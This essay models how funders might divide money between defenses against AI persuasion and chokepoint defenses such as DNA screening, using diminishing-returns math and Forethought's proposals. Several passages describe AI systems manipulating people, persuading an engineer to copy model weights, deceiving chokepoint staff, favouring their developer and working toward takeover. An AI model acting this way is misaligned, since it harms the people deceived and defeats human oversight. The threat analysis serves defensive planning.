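*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, applied this principle to global health. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and a year's preventive drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child. Cancer killed about 7,400 people of that age in high-income countries, and treating it costs far more. A funder choosing between the two would start with the cheapest malaria opportunities. As those ran out, saving a life would become more expensive,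 and the funder should begin paying for cancer treatment as well only when the next dollar would save as many lives there.

Oehlsen leaves catastrophic risks out of this account. The same reasoning applies to those risks, but the inputs have to be guesses because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented.

### A model for dividing the budget

If each doubling of spending on a route removes the same amount of risk, going from $10 million to $20 million removes as much risk as going from $100 million to $200 million. Each added dollar therefore removes ten times as much risk in the smaller budget.

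Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, derives this pattern for fields with many separate problems, where some take thousands of times as much work as others but are no more valuable on average. If the problems are spread about evenly across levels of difficulty, from those that cost thousands of dollars to solve to those that cost millions, each tenfold increase in spending yields roughly the same benefit. Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants this way by default, according to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*.

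Let r be a route's share of the risk and t its tractability, meaning the fraction of that risk removed by doubling the route's spending. Doubling the spending then removes r × t of the total risk. If the route already receives x dollars, the next dollar removes risk in proportion to r × t / x. A funder with a fixed budget removes the most risk by moving money between routes until this figure is the same for all of them, at which point each route's budget is proportional to r × t.

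For example, suppose persuasion has 20% of the risk and is a quarter as tractable as the physical and technical routes, which have the other 80%. With a tractability of 1 for persuasion and 4 for the others, persuasion's best share of the money is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.2), or about 6%.

A funder who followed risk alone would give persuasion defenses more than three times that share. But if they now get only 2% of the money, they are still underfunded, and the next dollar does about three times as much good there as on the other routes. It would do equal good in either place only if persuasion were about one-twelfth as tractable as the other routes.

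### What the funding ratios imply

The break-even point is the ratio of risk on the other routes to risk from persuasion, divided by the same ratio for funding. In the example, the risk ratio is 4 to 1 and the funding ratio is 49 to 1, so the break-even point is 4/49, or about one-twelfth.

The table repeats the calculation for four funding ratios and three possible shares of the risk. Each entry shows how tractable persuasion defenses must be, relative to chokepoint defenses, to deserve a larger share of the money.

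| Chokepoint money per $1 for information | Persuasion has 3% of the risk | 20% of the risk | 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 8 times | equal | 1/4 |
| $13 | 2.5 times | about 1/3 | 1/13 |
| $55 | about 3/5 | 1/14 | 1/55 |
| $125 | about 1/4 | 1/31 | 1/125 |

The $4 row matches the broadest count, which includes European and American public media. It is also close to the highest ratio for AI-motivated money in 2025 if forecasting grants are included. The $13 row uses AI-motivated commitments from 2026. The $55 row is the broad count of security and counter-influence programs in 2025, and the last row is that count without the American programs that have since closed.

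If persuasion accounts for a fifth of the risk, the case for more money is strong in the last two rows, because its defenses could be much less effective than screening or software repair and still deserve a larger share of funding. At only 3% of the risk, the case is weak in most rows. Being three-fifths as effective is a demanding requirement for a field that has trouble showing any results.

Nobody has measured which of the two sides is more tractable. The epidemic forecasts suggest that mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models would prevent most of the danger that AI adds, but much of that reduction would come from a law, and the forecasts don't show what another million dollars would achieve. The best hint that persuasion defenses are tractable is that Google made Gemini less willing to manipulate people after FAR.AI's test. A test is cheap compared with a medical stockpile,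 but Google's change was one company's response to one set of prompts.

### Catastrophes that need both steps

The model so far assigns each catastrophe to a single route, which leaves out the overlap between them.

Suppose again that persuasion accounts for 20% of the risk, but that the two sides are equally tractable. Without overlap, persuasion's best share of the money is also 20%. Now suppose that half of the persuasion risk must still pass a chokepoint, as a recruited biologist must when ordering DNA, and that a quarter of the other risk needs recruited people. Persuasion defenses then act on 40% of all the risk (their own 20% plus a quarter of the other 80%), and chokepoint defenses act on 90% (their own 80% plus half of the persuasion 20%). Persuasion's best share rises to 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. If persuasion is only a quarter as tractable, its best share is 10%, compared with 6%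 without overlap.

Overlap can also favor chokepoints. If every act of persuasion had to pass a chokepoint and nothing on the other routes needed recruited people, the best share of funding for persuasion defenses at equal tractability would be 0.2/1.2, or 17%. That is below 20% but far above the 2% or less that information resilience gets in the broad count.

These figures apply best to modest changes in spending. Once screening reliably stops the recruited biologist, preventing the recruitment adds little, so large programs in both areas would prevent fewer catastrophes than their separate effects added together.

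### Where the model breaks down

The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. In the model, doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar. In 2021, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. On that curve, doubling a budget lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 23%. Applying it to both sides of the earlier example, where persuasion has 20% of the risk, 2% of the money and a quarter of the tractability, would reverse the conclusion. The next dollar for persuasion defenses would do about a quarter as much good as one for chokepoints, because a small budget is much less of an advantage when returns diminish slowly.

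GiveWell's charities can absorb large sums by repeating a program in another district, so their returns curve may suit mask stockpiles better than research on manipulation. Even for research, though, returns may fall more slowly than the model assumes. In Cotton-Barratt's example, researchers face 100 problems, can't tell which are easy, and so divide their effort equally. Doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units then lowers the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

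Cotton-Barratt also warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field. DNA screening, for example, protects little until about half of suppliers take part. Tools that check claims may have a similar threshold, because a warning from a tool nobody trusts is useless. Below the threshold, a small grant may achieve nothing, and a funder who splits money between two such projects could waste all of it.

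The two columns are also too coarse for most funding decisions. An extra $10 million would raise the information budget in the broad count by about 7% and the physical and technical budget by only about 0.1%, but no donor would spread the money across every vaccine stockpile and government network. A donor could give it all to DNA screening and more than quadruple the identifiable grants, which come to about $3 million, though total spending on screening would rise by a smaller percentage because suppliers pay for much of their own. Persuasion defenses could therefore be underfunded compared with medical stockpiles and overfunded compared with screening.

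The model should count existing public spending whatever its motive, as long as it funds the same work that new money would. This favors the broad count over the narrow one, since a government program can help without mentioning AI. But an agency that traces Russian accounts does little to stop a chatbot from manipulating an engineer, and music programming on public radio does nothing to stop it. Work against manipulation by AI systems themselves has hardly any existing budget, so current spending barely reduces the value of the next dollar.

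*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that low funding is weaker evidence of good opportunities than diminishing returns alone would suggest. If other funders have similar values and choose well, they will already have funded the best work, and what remains unfunded may be no better than other options. This objection has limited force here because funders seem to have chosen their programs partly on the basis of staff shortages, politics and commercial interest, rather than how much risk the next dollar would remove.

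Money for information resilience could also come from general AI safety work, which receives most of Coefficient's AI funding. But that work includes alignment research, which could make models less likely to manipulate people. Moving a dollar from alignment to media literacy might therefore increase the danger from AI persuasion, even if moving the same dollar from medical stockpiles would reduce it.

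### Programs that do harm

In the model, spending never makes things worse, but some information programs could. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* identifies two main dangers in AI tools meant to help people find out what is true. A tool could steer its users toward false conclusions without anyone noticing, because in many subjects people can't quickly check its answers. People could also come to rely early on a mediocre or biased tool, which then keeps recommending itself, and better tools can't replace it.

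Tools for philosophy and strategy are the hardest to evaluate. A developer can score a forecasting tool by waiting to see what happens, but has no such test for whether an argument about the moral status of AI systems is sound. If the developer trains a tool on human approval instead, it may learn to produce arguments that people find satisfying whether or not they are sound, in which case a grant for the tool would fund persuasion.

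Forethought suggests making the tools open to inspection and paying independent groups to test them. It notes that testing could cost less than building the tools. Public evaluation is therefore a reasonable choice for a funder with a modest budget. It is also safer than funding the tools themselves, since a flawed test misleads fewer people than a flawed assistant that millions consult.

A program can also do harm by giving a government influence over what people may say, as critics of the American and British units argued. In the model, a harmful program has negative tractability, so its best budget is zero no matter how much of the risk comes from persuasion.

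### The case for better reasoning

The most ambitious argument for more funding is that better judgment would reduce the danger on every route. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that almost no powerful person wants an AI to take over, but that many underestimate the chance of it. It attributes most of the risk to avoidable mistakes and estimates that well-calibrated beliefs about the danger would more than halve the probability of an AI takeover.

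If this is right, information resilience helps with far more than the persuasion route. Suppose it acts on all of the risk while chokepoint defenses act on 90%, as in the overlap example. Information resilience should then get about 22% of the money even if it is only a quarter as tractable as chokepoint defenses.

But the estimate is one person's judgment, and it doesn't include how much it would cost to improve beliefs. Leaders may underestimate a danger because admitting it would cost them money or an election, and a more accurate forecast won't remove that incentive. Forethought acknowledges that political and self-serving motives already distort beliefs and won't disappear by themselves. The argument also supports only some of the work in the information column. Advice for ministers and AI companies could help them avoid an unforced error, but an investigation of fake accounts probably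 wouldn't.

The tools may be cheap. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a version of Community Notes for the whole internet, in which AI writes a correction and readers of different views judge it. Drafting each correction would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents, so $1 million would cover 10 million to 100 million posts. Another tool would highlight misleading rhetoric as someone reads. An hour of reading might contain 600 sentences, and checking each with five calls to a model would use about 3 million tokens. That would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, which is too much for most individual readers but affordable for a report that thousands of people will read.

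The low price makes the tools feasible, but it is also a reason more money might not help much. Forethought expects adoption and trust to be harder problems than the technology. Meta's experience supports this, since most of its volunteers' notes never appear because the raters don't agree on them. Using a model to write more notes would not resolve that disagreement.

Forethought also proposes public rankings of how honest and impartial AI models are. One example is a "flip test", which would ask a model the same question twice and change only which company or political side benefits. If the model consistently favored its own developer, its answers would differ. The rankings are probably a better use of money than tools for readers, because only a few companies make the leading models and each has reason to avoid a bad result. This would give the rankings some of the advantages of a chokepoint,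 although they would not stop someone who deliberately trains a manipulative model.

Some persuasion defenses are laws that would need little funding, so budgets would be a poor measure of the protection they provide, as with DNA screening. Forethought suggests banning payments to developers to make their AI favor the payer, and banning AIs from telling different audiences directly contradictory things. It also warns that a ban on AI falsehoods could become a political weapon, so the wording of such a law matters more than its funding.

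### Early influence on lasting habits

Forethought argues that funders shouldn't wait for better AI to make the tools cheaper, because good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. People with reliable information can recognize better tools, while people with poor information may reject them. AI also creates new feedback loops, since false content from one model can end up in the next model's training data, and the behavior of early assistants shapes what users expect and are willing to buy.

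Trust also takes time to earn. An organization that starts now could have given several years of accurate answers by the time a government needs urgent advice. Forethought adds that people may agree to trust a method before they know whose side it will favor. Once an AI system has answered a question about immigration or taxes, people who dislike the answer have a reason to reject the method.

The evidence for such lasting effects is thin. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good reasoning that reinforced itself, and cults as a case of bad reasoning that did the same. These examples show that self-reinforcing loops can exist, but not that a grant could start one. Harmful effects can also be corrected as people learn to distrust bad sources and opponents organize against propaganda. Forethought thinks AI will weaken these corrections by changing the information people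 see faster than they can adapt, which is plausible but untested.

Early work could also become obsolete. Forethought expects many technical improvements to be irrelevant within a couple of years, because larger models will achieve the same thing without special effort or because companies will do it with far more money. It therefore recommends projects that can use growing computing power, such as systems that write and score their own forecasting questions. It also favors demonstrations that convince AI companies and governments to invest, which can succeed even if the tool is soon out of date.

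The case for spending early is stronger for work that depends on people. Forethought gives the example of recording how researchers discuss a problem so that later models can learn from the discussions. More AI labor can't recover conversations that nobody recorded, or give a new organization a long track record. A funder who expects tools to become cheap soon could therefore postpone the software and pay now for records, public tests and institutions.

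A commenter on *AI for Epistemics* was more pessimistic about whether AI will help at all. They argued that it advances fastest where it gets quick feedback, as in mathematics, programming and manipulating people, and much more slowly in philosophy and long-term strategy. Another commenter expected general reasoning to improve as models get better at monitoring their own thinking.

A growing threat from persuasion is not enough to justify more spending on defenses against it, because those defenses may also become less tractable. If the first reader is right, both changes will happen, and they have opposite effects on the best budget. If the ratio of persuasion risk to other risk doubles while the relative tractability of persuasion defenses halves, the best division of the money stays the same.

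A commenter on the same article in Forethought's newsletter saw more promise in routine checking, because most of what people know reaches them through long chains of sources, and AI could trace those chains far more cheaply than human researchers. But the commenter suspected that the larger task is to make people want accurate beliefs, since people who feel threatened often look for allies instead of evidence. Funders can pay for source checking more easily than they can change that tendency.

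### The case for the present division

Defenders of the present division can cite the persuasion experiments, which found little lasting effect. If AI persuasion does little, its share of the risk may be near the bottom of the range, where the table gives little support for more funding.

This is a good reason to be careful about funding defenses against mass persuasion. It is a less convincing reason for caution about defenses against recruitment, because a brief change of mind is enough if the act is irreversible. An engineer persuaded to copy a model's weights could regret it the next morning, but the AI would already have the copy it needs. The experiments also measured attacks, so they don't show how well any defense works.

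Chokepoint defenses can also stop attackers without anyone having to know their motives, whereas a defense against one kind of manipulation might not work against another. A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops a biologist recruited by a chatbot, a terrorist who didn't need AI, or a careless student. Even an AI with a million devoted followers may still need a data center, so controlling access to data centers could limit what it can do.

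People operate the chokepoints, such as the supplier's employee who reviews a suspicious order and the official who approves an export license. An AI that deceives or persuades them can get through without breaking any rule. Some power also doesn't depend on a scarce material. For example, an officer who believes a false order already has soldiers and weapons. Better protection for the staff at a chokepoint would help with both problems, and a funder could reasonably count it as either chokepoint defense or information resilience.

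Political backlash is the most practical objection. A DNA screening program can lose its budget, but a program that judges political claims can lose its staff and public reputation along with its budget, as the American offices did. A donor might spend years building an organization that the next government refuses to work with.

That risk lowers the expected return but doesn't eliminate it. If a program has an even chance of closing before it does any good, its expected tractability falls by half. In the original example, persuasion's best share would drop from 6% to 3%, still more than 2%. Physical and technical programs also face political risk, as the cuts at CISA show.

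Information programs also differ in how much opposition they provoke. A government unit that asks a platform to remove posts provokes much more than a laboratory that tests whether a model will encourage violence. A reader who chooses to install a tool that checks sources has little reason to see it as censorship. The backlash is therefore a better argument against government units that judge public speech than against information programs as a whole.

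### Prevention, response and resilience

A funder also has to decide at what stage of a catastrophe a defense should work. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* distinguishes three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Resilience in this sense includes measures such as isolated communities and stored food. Information resilience belongs mostly to prevention and response, since it can keep people from being deceived or help them act together once something has gone wrong.

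A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is the product

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, which makes p one in a thousand. Reducing c by five percentage points halves the risk of extinction. Reducing g by five points lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times a given amount of money could halve each probability, and ignoring the number of percentage points.

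The same rule applies to a catastrophe that requires both a recruit and a dangerous material. Halving the chance of recruitment prevents as many of these catastrophes as halving the chance that the recruit gets the material. The epidemic forecasts imply that screening and AI safeguards together could cut the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, almost two halvings. Nobody has made such an estimate for recruitment, so a funder can't yet tell which chance would cost less to halve.

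Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should cover all three layers, because the easiest improvements in any layer eventually run out. A donor with only $1 million should probably choose the best single project, even if the other layers get nothing. The argument applies much more to governments, which already spend billions on physical and technical defenses and could pay for a serious program against manipulation with 1% of that money. It doesn't establish how much persuasion defenses should get, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not work out how to divide money between risks. They also leave out ways one layer could help or weaken another.

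Knowing how harm can spread helps in choosing among persuasion defenses. Some risks cascade, growing through many small steps as an epidemic does. Propaganda can spread this way from person to person, so investigators and journalists have many chances to respond, and they can achieve more if they start early. Other risks grow in a single large step at a point where a system concentrates power, as could happen if an AI persuaded a military commander or an engineer with access to a model's weights. There may be no time to respond, but blocking that step could be enough. For example, an AI company could require two people to approve any copying of weights, so that an AI would have to persuade both. That rule would cost far less than a national media literacy program and protect against this danger much more directly.

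Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss conditions that weaken many defenses without causing a catastrophe themselves. They mention bad global governance and note that cooperation against a spreading threat becomes harder when trust declines. Widespread manipulation could be another. If it led people to refuse vaccines, for instance, persuasion defenses would make existing biodefense spending more effective. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether reducing such conditions does more good on the margin than reducing specific risks.
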